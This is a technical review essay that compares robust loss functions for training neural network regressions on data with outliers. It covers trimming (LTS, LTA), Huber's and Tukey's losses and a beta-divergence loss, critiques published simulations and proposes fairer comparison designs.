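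Trimming half of the data was among the best methods throughout in test error, convergence and training time. Its main weakness was on clean data, where it trained some deep networks poorly. Trimming 10% was among the methods that suffered most from contamination. Trimming 25% sometimes failed at 40% contamination, as expected, but it also sometimes failed at 25% contamination.

Werner's example of a failure at 25% has five inputs and corrupts a quarter of all individual entries. About 82% of the rows then contain at least one bad entry, so even trimming half the sample can't leave only clean rows. It still did remarkably well, probably because the network had logistic units, so the bad inputs did little harm and mainly the bad responses mattered. The share of bad responses varied around a quarter, so trimming exactly 25% would have had the same problem as Rusiecki's preset trimming share.

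Werner concludes that Tukey's loss is unsuitable for networks because its gradient vanishes, but the way the loss was configured explains part of its poor results. The cut-off was fixed at 4.685, and the residuals were not divided by a scale. With raw responses, many residuals can exceed the cut-off early in training, and the network then stops learning. In the hardest settings, some Tukey networks "converged" after one or two epochs because every observation had a gradient of zero. If the responses are scaled to between 0 and 1 and the predictions stay in that range, no residual exceeds 1, and even an observation with a residual of 1 keeps 91% of its weight. The loss is then close to the squared loss and gives little protection against outliers. The comparison with Huber's loss was also uneven, because Huber's threshold adapted to the residuals.

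### Scaling the responses to run from 0 to 1

The scaling formula is

(y − smallest y) / (largest y − smallest y)

Werner found that many more networks converged when the responses were scaled, usually in fewer epochs. The test errors were also lower, but partly because scaling changed the units in which they were measured.

Scaling the responses to between 0 and 1 relies on the smallest and largest response, and both can be outliers. If the good responses lie between −5 and 5 and the outliers are near 1,000, the good ones occupy only the bottom 1% of the scaled range. The network then has to learn a pattern that varies by about 0.01, while the outliers lie near 1. No scaled response exceeds 1, so outliers can't make the weights infinite, and the breakdown point is no longer informative.

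This can also affect when training stops. Werner's program stopped once all derivatives fell below 0.01. If the good responses are squeezed into 1% of the range, their derivatives under a squared loss are about a hundred times smaller than on clean scaled data, so training may stop before the network has learned their pattern. Half-sample trimming sometimes converged very quickly on scaled data and then predicted badly. Werner attributes this to excessive trimming, but stopping too soon could be another reason. Subtracting the median and dividing by the MAD would avoid the problem, as long as outliers are a minority.

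One of the three test functions also makes the results harder to interpret. As printed, it raises the absolute value of a normally distributed quantity to the power −2/3, which goes to infinity as the quantity approaches zero. We calculate that with five inputs, about 1% of the clean responses exceed 10, the centre of the mildest outliers. A few such values can dominate an average squared error.

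Werner recommends replacing the squared loss with Huber's loss or a trimmed squared loss, and the simulation supports this for scaled responses and logistic units. It also revealed a problem that neither loss removes. In the deep logistic networks with raw responses, training with the squared loss converged more often than in shallow networks, often quickly, and sometimes more often with outliers than without. The test errors were still huge. Werner interprets this as overfitting, in which the network had learned the outliers. Even the smallest network had 181 weights for 150 observations.

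### When the network fits the outliers

Two extra sigmoid units are enough to reach an outlier. With one input, the function

10 σ(100(x − 0.45)) − 10 σ(100(x − 0.55))

rises to 9.9 at x = 0.5 and stays below 0.001 outside the range from 0.35 to 0.65. Adding it to a network lets the network hit a response that is about 10 too high, without changing its predictions for any observation outside that range.

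A straight line can't move closer to an outlier without moving away from other observations, and their influence on the fit keeps it from reaching the outlier. A flexible network can fit the outlier without fitting the other observations worse, so even the bounded influence that Huber's loss gives the outlier is enough for the network to fit it if training lasts long enough. The outlier's residual is then close to zero, and no rule based on residuals can identify it.

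If a network can pass through every training point, including the outliers, doing so gives zero loss under least squares, Huber's loss, Tukey's loss, LTS and LTA. Trimmed losses also have zero-loss solutions that ignore the outliers, but their loss is no lower than that of a network that fits every point.

Trimming can even give a lower loss to a network that fits the outliers. Suppose 97 of 100 observations have normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the other three are gross outliers, and LTS sums the h = 90 smallest squared residuals. At the true function, LTS drops the three outliers and the seven good observations with the largest residuals, and the trimmed sum is about 2.5. If the network adds a narrow spike through each outlier, those three residuals become zero, so LTS can drop ten good observations instead of seven, and the trimmed sum falls to about 2.1.

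The outcome also depends on how training begins. If the first predictions are near zero, gross outliers have the largest residuals, and a program that drops them from the first step does not train the network to fit them. Rusiecki's LTS algorithm begins with ordinary training on all the data. A large network may fit the outliers during this stage. Their residuals are then small, so a rule that sets h from the residuals cannot detect them.

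Trimming alone works for many nonlinear models of limited flexibility. *Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression* (You and Liu, 2026) studies estimators that minimise the average loss between two quantiles, a class that includes LTS. Under its conditions, a small change in the data distribution causes only a small change in the estimate if and only if the estimator trims the largest losses. The paper also bounds the error when an adversary corrupts part of the sample, and the bound doesn't require filtering out unusual inputs first. Its examples are polynomial, logarithmic, exponential and power curves, which can't bend towards each outlier separately when there is enough data.

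### A penalty on the function's variation

In *Outlier-robust neural network training* (2023, revised in 2025), Akifumi Okuno and Shotaro Yagishita combine trimming with a limit on how much the network's function can vary. They note that trimming with a parameter penalty gives the parameters a high breakdown point, even in nonlinear models, but that the usual weight penalty often doesn't stop a network from fitting outliers.

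Their measure of variation uses derivatives of the function. With one input it is

C(f) = ∫ |f⁽ᵏ⁾(x)|^q dx

where f⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th derivative and the integral covers the range of the inputs. For k = 1 and q = 2 this is the total squared slope, and for k = 2 it measures how sharply the function bends. With several inputs, C is a weighted average over the different partial derivatives. The functional breakdown point is the smallest share of replaced observations that can make C infinite.

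They then train the network to minimise

½ (sum of the h smallest squared residuals)/n + λ C(f)

and prove that the functional breakdown point is at least (n − h + 1)/n. The proof is short:

1. Fix any function f₀ that the network can represent, without looking at the bad data.
2. If the opponent replaces at most n − h observations, at least h original ones remain. The trimmed part of the loss at f₀ is therefore no larger than the ordinary squared loss of f₀ on the original data. So the total loss at f₀ is at most some number M that doesn't depend on the replacements.
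3. The trained network minimises the total loss, so its loss is also at most M.
4. Both parts of the loss are non-negative, so λC is at most M, and C is at most M/λ.

The argument works for any network whose final loss is no higher than that of f₀, even if training doesn't reach the exact minimum. The network's own starting function can serve as f₀. Local minima therefore matter much less here than for linear LTS, where they undermine the guarantee.

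However, the theorem guarantees little, because it does not rely on good observations being in the majority. With h = 1 it gives a breakdown point of 1, even though the network could then fit a smooth curve through the outliers and ignore all the good data.

The limit M/λ can also be too loose to exclude spikes. The experiment below has two inputs and noise of standard deviation 0.2, with λ = 0.001, k = 1 and q = 2. The algorithm averages the penalty over random points in the input region, so we do the same. If f₀ is the true function, then under the theorem the average squared slope can exceed the true function's by up to 20. A bell-shaped spike of height 5 adds only about 1, whatever its width, so a network with a spike through each of the three outliers would easily stay within this limit.

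In practice, the protection depends on the balance between the two parts of the loss. In the earlier calculation, fitting three outliers lowered the trimmed sum from 2.5 to 2.1, which lowers the first part of the loss by about 0.002. With k = 1, three spikes add 0.003 to the penalty, which only slightly outweighs that reduction. With k = 2, three spikes with a standard deviation of 0.2 add about 0.11, so a network that minimises the loss will not produce them.

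The more inputs a network has, the less a narrow spike adds to the penalty. A spike of height A and width s has k-th derivatives of about A/sᵏ, over a volume of about s^J, where J is the number of inputs. With q = 2, it adds about A² s^(J − 2k) to the penalty. If J is greater than 2k, this amount goes to zero as the spike gets narrower. With five inputs, the penalty must use at least third derivatives to rule out arbitrarily narrow spikes, though a network of limited size may have trouble producing them.

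### The test with three outliers

Okuno and Yagishita tested the method on functions of two inputs, sampled on a grid of 100 points. They moved three of the 100 responses to about 5, while the true functions in the first two columns below never exceed 1. The networks had three hidden layers of 100 sigmoid units each, with about 20,600 weights in total, and the trimmed networks used h = 90. The table gives the mean squared error on clean test points over five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

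| Method | "Checkered" function | "Stripe" function | Linear function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear fit, Huber's loss | 0.124 (0.004) | 0.498 (0.016) | 0.001 (0.001) |
| Network, Huber's loss | 0.634 (0.608) | 0.488 (0.475) | 0.043 (0.025) |
| Network, Tukey's loss | 0.458 (0.655) | 0.304 (0.395) | 0.017 (0.009) |
| Network, trimming and penalty, k = 1 | 0.088 (0.090) | 0.223 (0.238) | 0.010 (0.004) |
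| Network, trimming and penalty, k = 2 | 0.061 (0.016) | 0.119 (0.047) | 0.007 (0.001) |

On the checkered function, the Huber network's average error was about five times that of a linear fit, which can't represent the function. The network with trimming and the second-derivative penalty had half the linear fit's error. The results with k = 1 were worse and much less stable, which agrees with our calculation about spikes.

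The Huber network's average of 0.634 comes from only five runs with a standard deviation of 0.608, so its standard error is about 0.27. The network therefore does worse than the linear fit by only about two standard errors. The ranking of the Huber and Tukey networks is also uncertain.

The checkered column is also inconsistent with its printed formula, sin(2x₁)cos(2x₂). That function has a mean square of 0.25 over the test region and is uncorrelated with both inputs, so no linear fit can have an error below 0.25, yet the linear fit's error in the table is 0.124. The experiment probably used a function with smaller values than the printed one. Since a linear fit can do no better than a constant here, 0.124 is roughly that function's variance. The best method's error of 0.061 would then mean that it missed about half of the variation. In the stripe column, which agrees with its formula, the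 best method missed about a quarter.

A separate test on the checkered function removed one part of the method at a time:

| Training | Error (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Trimming alone | 0.187 (0.021) |
| Penalty alone, with the squared loss | 0.356 (0.057) |
| Trimming and penalty | 0.064 (0.005) |

With trimming alone, the network was right in most places but had sharp peaks at the outliers. With the penalty alone, it had no sharp peaks, but the squared loss still let the outliers pull the smooth function strongly towards them over a wide area. The spreads are small, so these results are better evidence for combining trimming with the penalty than the comparison with the Huber network is.

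The peaks under trimming alone may come partly from the training method. To avoid sorting the residuals directly, Okuno and Yagishita give each observation an extra number ξᵢ and minimise

(1/n) Σ (rᵢ − ξᵢ)² + (sum of the h smallest ξᵢ²)/n

At the best values of ξ, this objective equals half the trimmed loss. For a dropped observation, ξᵢ equals the residual, so the observation does not affect the weights. But the program learns the ξᵢ together with the weights, so unless ξᵢ starts at the residual, an outlier affects the weights until ξᵢ reaches it. If the trimmed-only network was trained this way, it may have fitted outliers that sorting the residuals directly would have dropped from the start.

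The baselines also had no penalty to limit their flexibility. A network with 20,600 weights can fit both the outliers and the ordinary noise in 100 observations, and the penalty reduces both kinds of overfitting. Testing a Huber network with the same penalty would have shown how much of the gain depends on trimming, and running the baselines on clean data would have shown how much of their error came from outliers.

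The Tukey baseline had a cut-off of 4.685. If this was applied to raw residuals, it was about 23 times the noise level, and outliers at points where the true function is above 0.3 would still have influenced a network that fitted the good data well.

On three real data sets, they raised 5% of the training responses by two standard deviations, again with five runs. For car fuel consumption, the errors were about 0.8 for the Huber network and 0.21 to 0.23 for versions of the new method. For house prices, they were about 2.1 and 0.45 to 0.48. On data about liver disorders, the new method had errors of 1.5 to 1.6, compared with 1.15 for a network that repeatedly excludes observations with high losses. The size of the errors suggests that the responses had a variance of about 1. If so, predicting the average for everyone would have beaten every method on the liver data.

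The method needs a value for λ, and a user with contaminated data has no clean test set for choosing it. Okuno and Yagishita held back 20% of the contaminated data and scored each setting by its trimmed error there, which counts only the 90% of observations with the smallest errors. In ten trials on synthetic data, the average scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the average errors on clean data. This check can detect spikes that don't show up in the training residuals, because a spike through a training outlier doesn't help to predict the held-out observations.

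## The three losses as comparison points in network studies, 2014 to 2026

After 2013, researchers began to compare several robust losses on the same networks and data. The rankings in these comparisons depend on the losses themselves, the settings of each loss and the test score.

### Trimming compared with filtering

In 2014 Rusiecki and colleagues tested nine methods on seven regression tasks. The methods combined three losses (the squared error, LTA and the median squared residual) with three ways of treating the data. The first left the data unchanged. The second removed observations whose responses differed too much from those of their nine nearest neighbours. The third kept every observation but divided its error by an anomaly score, which is high when the observation's inputs are close to its neighbours' inputs but its response is far from theirs.

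They contaminated only the training responses and measured the squared error on clean test data. The table gives the results at their noise setting of 0.4, which makes each response in the first four tasks an outlier with probability 40%. For the last three tasks, they raised 35% of the responses by two to four standard deviations.

| Task | Squared error | LTA | Filter, then squared error | Filter, then LTA | Anomaly scores with LTA |
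|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function A | 0.59 | 0.0063 | 0.014 | 0.0059 | 0.0035 |
| Function B | 1.90 | 0.021 | 0.0081 | 0.0076 | 0.0062 |
| Function C (spiral) | 2.58 | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.0046 |
| Building energy use | 15.6 | 0.026 | 0.034 | 0.029 | not reported |
| Concrete strength | 2.26 | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Crime | 2.23 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Steel | 1.61 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

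LTA has a far lower error than ordinary training on most of the seven tasks, but filtering the data and then training with the ordinary squared error beats LTA alone on four of them. Such a filter takes little computation and works with any network, so it would be a useful baseline, but the later comparisons of losses described below don't include it.

The upward shift in the average response explains the errors of ordinary training on the last three tasks. Raising 35% of the responses by an average of 3.3 standard deviations raises the average response by 1.17, and a network that learns a curve 1.17 too high has an extra squared error of 1.36. On the steel data, adding this to the clean-data error of 0.07 gives 1.43, close to the observed 1.61.

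The results for concrete strength are less informative because the networks had learned very little after only 12 training epochs. Rusiecki and colleagues standardised the data, so predicting the average strength for every sample would give an error of about 1. Even without added noise, the error was 0.79 with ordinary training and 1.06 with LTA.

The study did not include LTS or Huber's loss, so it supports trimming only in the form of LTA.

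### Scores that drop the largest errors

Kalina and Vidnerová (2020), in *Regression Neural Networks with a Highly Robust Loss Function*, extended LTS to radial basis function networks, which sum bell-shaped functions around chosen centres. They also proposed a loss that gives observations gradually less weight as their residuals rise in rank. On four data sets, a version with linearly falling weights and some trimming gave the smallest robust prediction error in various situations.

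Whether the score is a robust error matters a great deal. Kalina, Vidnerová and Janáček (2024), in *Highly robust training of regularized radial basis function networks*, evaluated 405 networks, one for each combination of nine methods, three types of regularisation and 15 public data sets. They added no outliers. LTS and LTA kept 75% of the training observations, and the trimmed mean squared error (TMSE) kept the 75% of test observations with the smallest errors. The table shows the averages for networks with a penalty on the squared weights.

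| Training loss | Mean squared error | TMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.405 | 0.369 |
| Least absolute deviations | 0.443 | 0.307 |
| LTS | 0.574 | 0.245 |
| LTA | 0.592 | 0.264 |
| Trimming between two quantile networks | 0.469 | 0.221 |

Least squares is the best of the five on one score and the worst on the other. Kalina and Vidnerová, in *On Robust Training of Regression Neural Networks*, found the same reversal on three data sets with two types of network, where every LTS and LTA network had a higher mean squared error and a lower TMSE than its least-squares counterpart. On the car fuel consumption data, replacing least squares with LTS raised the mean squared error of a multilayer perceptron from 60.8 to 69.4 and cut its TMSE from 28.9 to 14.3.

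For example, suppose 80 responses equal 0, 20 equal 10, and the model is a single constant. Least squares predicts 2, with a mean squared error of 16 and a TMSE of 4. LTS with h = 75 predicts 0, with a mean squared error of 20 and a TMSE of 0. The LTS prediction is right if the tens are typing errors, but if they are genuine, it is wrong for a fifth of the population, and the TMSE leaves those errors out.

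The same question arises with the data on crime in US communities, which Kalina and colleagues examined more closely. LTS halved the TMSE there, from 0.33 to 0.17 (in hundredths), but raised the mean squared error from 1.50 to 2.67. These figures imply that the average squared error on the worst-predicted quarter of the communities doubled, from 5.0 to 10.2. Kalina and colleagues prefer the TMSE because outliers distort the mean squared error. That is a good reason if the records for the worst-predicted communities are faulty, but these communities may simply have unusual crime rates.

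The averages over the 15 data sets are also hard to interpret. Kalina and colleagues scaled every response to the range 0 to 1, so predicting 0.5 everywhere would give a mean squared error of at most 0.25, yet every mean squared error in the table is above 0.4. Either the table uses other units or a few data sets with very poor predictions dominate the averages. Their pairwise comparisons avoid this problem. LTS had a lower TMSE than least squares in 87% of 225 comparisons, and LTA beat LTS in 46%. LTS and LTA did not differ significantly on any score.

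The winning method trains two networks to estimate a low and a high quantile, then fits a third by least squares to the observations between those quantiles. Cross-validation selected the quantiles from 25 combinations, while LTS and LTA had one fixed trimming share. Some of the winning method's advantage may come from this extra tuning.

### Thresholds in two recent studies

Comparisons with Huber's loss often leave unclear how the threshold relates to the residuals. Moradi and Paynabar (2025), in *RDDPM*, used robust losses to train a diffusion model to find defects in product photographs. A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise added to an image, so training it is a regression with the noise as the response. They defined one version with Huber's loss and one with LTS, which drops the images with the largest errors from each batch.

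The reported experiments use Huber's loss with a threshold of 0.2. On the full set of photographs, this loss raised the probability of ranking a defective pixel above a normal one from 0.76 to 0.78 for familiar types of defect, and from 0.69 to 0.71 for new ones. The study gives no separate results for LTS, so it provides no evidence about trimming.

Moradi and Paynabar describe their threshold of 0.2 as 10% of the range of pixel values. But the residuals are errors in predicting standard normal noise, so 0.2 is a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. They also tried a threshold of zero, which they equate with the absolute error, and it gave the worst detection scores. At that threshold, the formula they print equals zero for every residual, so a program that used it without first dividing by the threshold would learn nothing.

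Noel, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Alternate loss functions and regression models that achieve robustness to outliers*, proposed two smooth losses, one of which is √(r² + ε), and compared them with Huber's. They scaled the responses of three data sets to between 0 and 1, added 0.5 to 20% to 30% of the training responses, and tested on clean data. On the wine quality data, the root-mean-square error was 0.162 with √(r² + ε), 0.199 with Huber's loss and 0.211 with the squared error.

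Noel and colleagues do not give the threshold they used for Huber's loss in these experiments. In their plots it is 0.5, and a common software default is 1. With either value, Huber's loss would barely clip an outlier of 0.5, which would explain why it did little better than the squared error. The new loss behaves much like Huber's with a threshold of √ε, which is 0.1 for the ε in their plots. Running Huber's loss with a threshold of 0.1 would have shown whether the new formula helps or only the smaller threshold does.

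### The β-divergence loss

The most extensive recent comparison comes from Ghosh and Jana, who in February 2026 proposed training networks with the β-divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For normal errors, and leaving out a constant, their loss is

L(θ, σ) = (σ√(2π))^(−β) × [1/√(1 + β) − ((1 + β)/β) × (1/n) Σ exp(−βrᵢ²/(2σ²))]

where θ contains the network's weights and σ is the standard deviation of the good errors. As β goes to zero, the method becomes maximum likelihood, which for normal errors means least squares. For positive β, an observation pulls on the fit with a force proportional to

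r exp(−βr²/(2σ²))

This is a redescending loss like Tukey's biweight, except that the influence of a large residual approaches zero smoothly without reaching it. The next table gives the properties of the loss at the five values of β they tested. We calculate the efficiency for the location problem with normal errors.

| β | Residual with the strongest pull | Weight at 3σ | Weight at 5σ | Efficiency |
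|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2σ | 64% | 29% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 1.8σ | 26% | 2% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 1.4σ | 11% | 0.2% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 1.2σ | 4% | 0.02% | 76% |
| 1 | 1.0σ | 1% | almost 0 | 65% |

The program estimates σ together with the weights, so the loss adapts to the units of the response:

1. Start with random weights, and set σ to 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation of the untrained network's residuals.
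2. Hold σ fixed and train the weights for 100 epochs in batches of 32.
3. Hold the weights fixed and find the σ that minimises the loss, with a lower limit of 0.001.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling appreciably.

Ghosh and Jana prove that if each weight update lowers the loss sufficiently, the loss never rises and any limit of the procedure is a stationary point, though not necessarily the global minimum. With mini-batches, the guarantee holds only on average.

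They also show that when β is positive, a bad response at any observed input has bounded influence on the predictions. Their results cover ReLU networks, which they handle as limits of smooth networks.

### The 50% breakdown theorem

The main theorem gives the method a breakdown point of 50% for every β above 0 and up to 1, and of zero for β = 0. Breakdown here means that the predictions at the training inputs, or the estimate of σ, go to infinity. The theorem makes several assumptions:

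- The network can represent the true function, and the good errors follow the assumed distribution. This must be log-concave, as the normal and Laplace distributions are.
- The inputs are correct, and the same share of responses is bad at every input.
- The bad responses have a probability density that does not become infinitely concentrated, and they move off to infinity.
- The estimate is the global minimum of the loss for the contaminated distribution, so the theorem does not cover a program that stops at a local minimum.

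These assumptions exclude an opponent who corrupts the inputs or concentrates the bad responses in one region. They also exclude a broken sensor that always returns the same number, because the distribution of a constant has no density.

The proof compares the true function with a fit that breaks down as the bad responses move away. At the true function, the bad responses' weights go to zero. For the fit that breaks down, the proof assumes that the overlap between the predicted distribution and the bad responses also goes to zero. But a network can break down by following the bad responses, in which case the overlap does not go to zero. The same step would imply that the method withstands about 90% contamination at β = 0.1, far above the highest attainable breakdown point of about 50%.

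A counterexample shows that the gap matters. Let the good errors have a standard deviation of 1, and let 40% of the responses at every input lie far above the true function, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With β = 0.5, we calculate a loss of −0.42 for the best fit to the good responses and −0.45 for the best fit to the bad ones. The global minimum therefore fits the bad responses, however far away they are, and the network can reach them by raising its output intercept.

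The loss is lower for a function that fits the bad group because that group is less spread out, which allows a smaller σ. If the bad responses are normally distributed and at least as spread out as the good ones, the true function has the lower loss at any contamination below 50%, and the theorem's conclusion holds. In Ghosh and Jana's simulations, the bad responses were always much more spread out than the good errors.

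### Seven functions and up to 30% contamination

Ghosh and Jana simulated 1,000 data sets for each of seven functions, with 100 to 800 observations in each set. They corrupted 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the observations by replacing the errors in the responses and, for the sixth function only, the inputs as well. They then measured the mean squared error on new, uncontaminated data. The table gives the test errors at 30% contamination.

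| Function | Least squares | LTS | LTA | Huber | Tukey | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: \|x\|^(2/3) | 0.3872 | 0.3876 | 0.0171 | 0.0376 | 0.0139 | 0.0218 | 0.0128 |
| 2: sin(x)/x | 0.4632 | 0.4629 | 0.0161 | 0.0621 | 0.0193 | 0.0114 | 0.0115 |
| 3: Doppler curve | 0.4102 | 0.4102 | 0.0256 | 0.0667 | 0.0181 | 0.0140 | 0.0145 |
| 4: two inputs, one peak and one trough | 0.4019 | 0.4023 | 0.0272 | 0.0447 | 0.0218 | 0.0160 | 0.0163 |
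| 5: spiral | 0.0637 | 0.0632 | 0.0156 | 0.0210 | 0.0487 | 0.0130 | 0.0136 |
| 6: three bumps, bad inputs too | 0.2300 | 0.6594 | 0.2201 | 0.2244 | 0.0126 | 0.0080 | 0.0098 |
| 7: seven inputs | 23.305 | 23.305 | 14.414 | 16.593 | 7.170 | 3.098 | 4.002 |

The third function is a wave whose frequency changes along the curve. The network had five hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, and each data set had 800 observations. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, so even the true function would have a test error of 0.010. The bad errors averaged 2. When 30% of the errors were bad, the average response was 0.6 too high, which adds 0.36 to the squared error of a network that learns the average. The network trained with least squares had an error of 0.41, so it roughly learned the average.

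We can also estimate how well any method could do. On clean data, least squares had an error of 0.0126, or 0.0026 above the noise. If this excess is inversely proportional to the number of observations, least squares on the 560 good observations alone would have an error of about 0.0137. The β-divergence reached 0.0140 without information about which observations were good. An LTS fit that dropped the 240 bad observations should have reached about the same error.

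### LTS without trimming

LTS had an error of 0.4102, identical to that of least squares. Their training and test errors match to every printed digit on functions 3 and 7 at all four contamination levels. Their errors also match on all three real data sets, and differ by about 1% or less on functions 1, 2, 4 and 5. The results for LTA and the mean absolute error match in the same way on functions 3, 6 and 7. Functions 3 and 6 are among the three tabulated in the main text.

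Averages over 1,000 random data sets would not match so exactly if one method had dropped a noticeable share of the observations. LTS therefore probably trimmed nothing in these experiments, so h was in effect equal to n. Confirming this would require the code, which Ghosh and Jana offer on request.

They say that they chose h adaptively by Rusiecki's 2013 recommendation, but that rule normally drops some observations, about 8% on clean normal data. For the third function at 30% contamination, we calculate that the rule keeps only about an eighth of the data if it uses the residuals of a fully trained least-squares network, because the good residuals are all close to −0.6 and most of them exceed the cut-off.

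The program may compute h for all 800 observations but then keep the h smallest residuals in each mini-batch of 32. If so, it drops no observations whenever h is 32 or more, which could explain the results. This is only a guess about the code, but the mistake is easy to make, and printing the share of dropped observations during training would reveal it.

Ghosh and Jana conclude that LTS deteriorates significantly under stronger contamination. If they trimmed nothing, their results provide little evidence about LTS. In Werner's much larger simulation, however, trimming half of the data was among the best methods.

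### Corrupted inputs

The sixth function is different because LTS did worse than least squares there. The two methods had the same errors on clean data, but at 10% contamination the test errors were 0.207 for LTS and 0.056 for least squares, and at 30% they were 0.659 and 0.230. LTS therefore probably trimmed some points.

Ghosh and Jana took the network for this function from *Robust Regression Analysis Based on the K-Divergence* (2024), which proposes weights based on a density estimate to limit the effect of outliers in both inputs and outputs. The good inputs lie in a square with side length 2, and the true function stays close to or below 1. The bad inputs are scattered over a square with 100 times the area, and their responses average 10.

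Only about 1% of the bad inputs fall inside the smaller square, where the test data lie. A flexible network can therefore fit the good observations in the middle and the bad ones around them, which limits how much the bad ones distort the least squares fit in the middle. Fitting is difficult at the edge of the smaller square, where the fitted surface has to climb steeply.

Trimming can backfire, possibly because a flexible network can closely fit isolated outliers far from the centre, so their residuals may be small. The largest residuals may then occur near the edge, on both good and bad observations. If LTS drops those observations, the distant outliers determine the fitted surface near the edge, and the errors spread into the test region. This is a conjecture, since the published results don't show which observations LTS dropped.

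LTA and Huber's loss did about as badly as least squares at 30% contamination. Huber's result is expected, because a convex loss gives no protection against bad leverage points in a linear model. LTA had the same error as the mean absolute error loss, so it was probably not trimming either. The redescending losses did far better, with errors of 0.0126 for Tukey's loss and 0.0080 for the β-divergence with β = 0.3. The breakdown theorem doesn't cover corrupted inputs, so the β-divergence did better than the theorem guarantees. But most of the bad responses are so much larger than the good ones that a histogram of the responses would also reveal them.

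### Five settings for one method

Ghosh and Jana reported results for five values of β and compared the best of them with a single setting for each competing method. The best β can be identified only from the test errors, so the comparison favours the new method. The best value also changes with the contamination level. For the third function, β = 0.1 has an error of 0.0132 at 10% contamination but 0.3148 at 30%.

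We can remove this advantage by fixing β in advance. At 30% contamination, β = 0.5 beats every rival on all seven functions. A fixed β of 0.3 loses to Tukey's loss and LTA on the first function. At 10% contamination, Tukey's loss matches or beats β = 0.5 on five of the seven functions. The evidence for the β-divergence is therefore strong at heavy contamination, but at light contamination the β-divergence has no consistent advantage over Tukey's loss.

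The competing methods might also have done better with other settings. Huber's threshold of 1.345 suits about 6% contamination, and the minimax threshold for 30% is about half as large. The paper does not describe how the program scaled the residuals for Huber's and Tukey's losses. For the third function at 30% contamination, raw residuals would give test errors of about 0.21 for Huber and 0.17 for Tukey in a large sample. The reported errors are 0.067 and 0.018, so the program probably rescaled the residuals. However, with an accurate scale, Huber's error should be about 0.02, so the scale estimate used with Huber's loss may have been too large.

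Ghosh and Jana also did not always use the same network for every method. For the first function, they used 5 hidden units for most methods but 7 or 11 for Tukey's, because it did poorly with fewer. On the seventh function, Tukey's loss had an error of 13.7 on clean data. By our calculation, predicting zero for every input would give 14.5, so many of the Tukey networks seem to have learned nothing. This failure more likely came from the starting point or the scale than from the loss itself, and a few restarts might have prevented it.

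### Training scores and trivial predictions

The seventh function also shows why the training TMSE is a poor guide to test error. The network had 2,011 weights for 200 observations, so it could fit the outliers. At 30% contamination, training with the mean absolute error gave the lowest training TMSE, 0.025, compared with 0.138 for β = 0.3, but its error on clean test data was 14.4, compared with 3.1 for β = 0.3. Trimming the largest training errors does not remove outliers that the network has fitted, because their errors are small. Ghosh and Jana nevertheless used the training TMSE to choose the size of most of the networks, including this one, which may have favoured networks that were too large.

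We calculate that predicting the median of the contaminated responses for every input would give a test error of about 2.9, slightly lower than that of the best network here. At 10% contamination, β = 0.3 gave an error of 2.3, which was better than such a constant prediction. Including the median as a baseline would have made these comparisons clear.

On the real data, Ghosh and Jana added no outliers and had no clean test set. They used ten-fold cross-validation and dropped the largest 20% of the squared test errors. The table shows the results in the paper's units.

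| Method | Aircraft wing noise | Concrete strength | Boston house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.145 | 14.04 | 0.172 |
| LTS | 0.145 | 14.04 | 0.172 |
| LTA | 0.123 | 11.74 | 0.154 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.126 | 11.63 | 0.153 |
| Huber | 0.125 | 12.37 | 0.157 |
| Tukey | 0.114 | 12.08 | 0.150 |
| β = 0.3 | 0.113 | 11.45 | 0.144 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.119 | 10.95 | 0.145 |

The best β beats the best rival by 1% to 6%. But Ghosh and Jana used the same cross-validated TMSE to choose β and to measure its performance, and they tried only one setting for each of the other methods. They take the improvement over least squares as a sign of outliers in the data, but it could also mean that some houses or concrete mixtures are harder to predict than others. They do not report the ordinary mean squared error, which might have reversed the ranking, as it did for Kalina and colleagues.

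### A fairer comparison

Tuning the methods equally would be simple. Each could have five settings, such as five values of β, five thresholds for Huber's and Tukey's losses, and five trimming shares between 10% and 50% for LTS and LTA. Researchers would choose among them using the same validation score. Validation data usually contain outliers too, so the score has to be robust and drop at least as many observations as there are outliers.

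The final test in a simulation should use clean data and include every prediction error in the score. Unlike a matching trimmed mean squared error (TMSE), this test does not favour a trimmed loss, and it penalises methods that ignore a rare but genuine group of observations. With real data, researchers can report both the mean squared error and the TMSE, then examine the observations responsible for the difference. The TMSE is the better guide if those observations are recording errors, and the mean squared error is better if they are valid cases.

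The comparisons should also vary the type of contamination, not just the amount. Ghosh and Jana mostly used random responses with widely scattered errors, which suit a redescending loss. A harder test would include tight clusters, like the one in the counterexample to their theorem, and bad inputs with plausible responses. Each method should also receive the same network, the same number of restarts and similar computing time. The β-divergence program trains for 100 epochs between updates of σ, but Ghosh and Jana do not report how long they trained the other methods.
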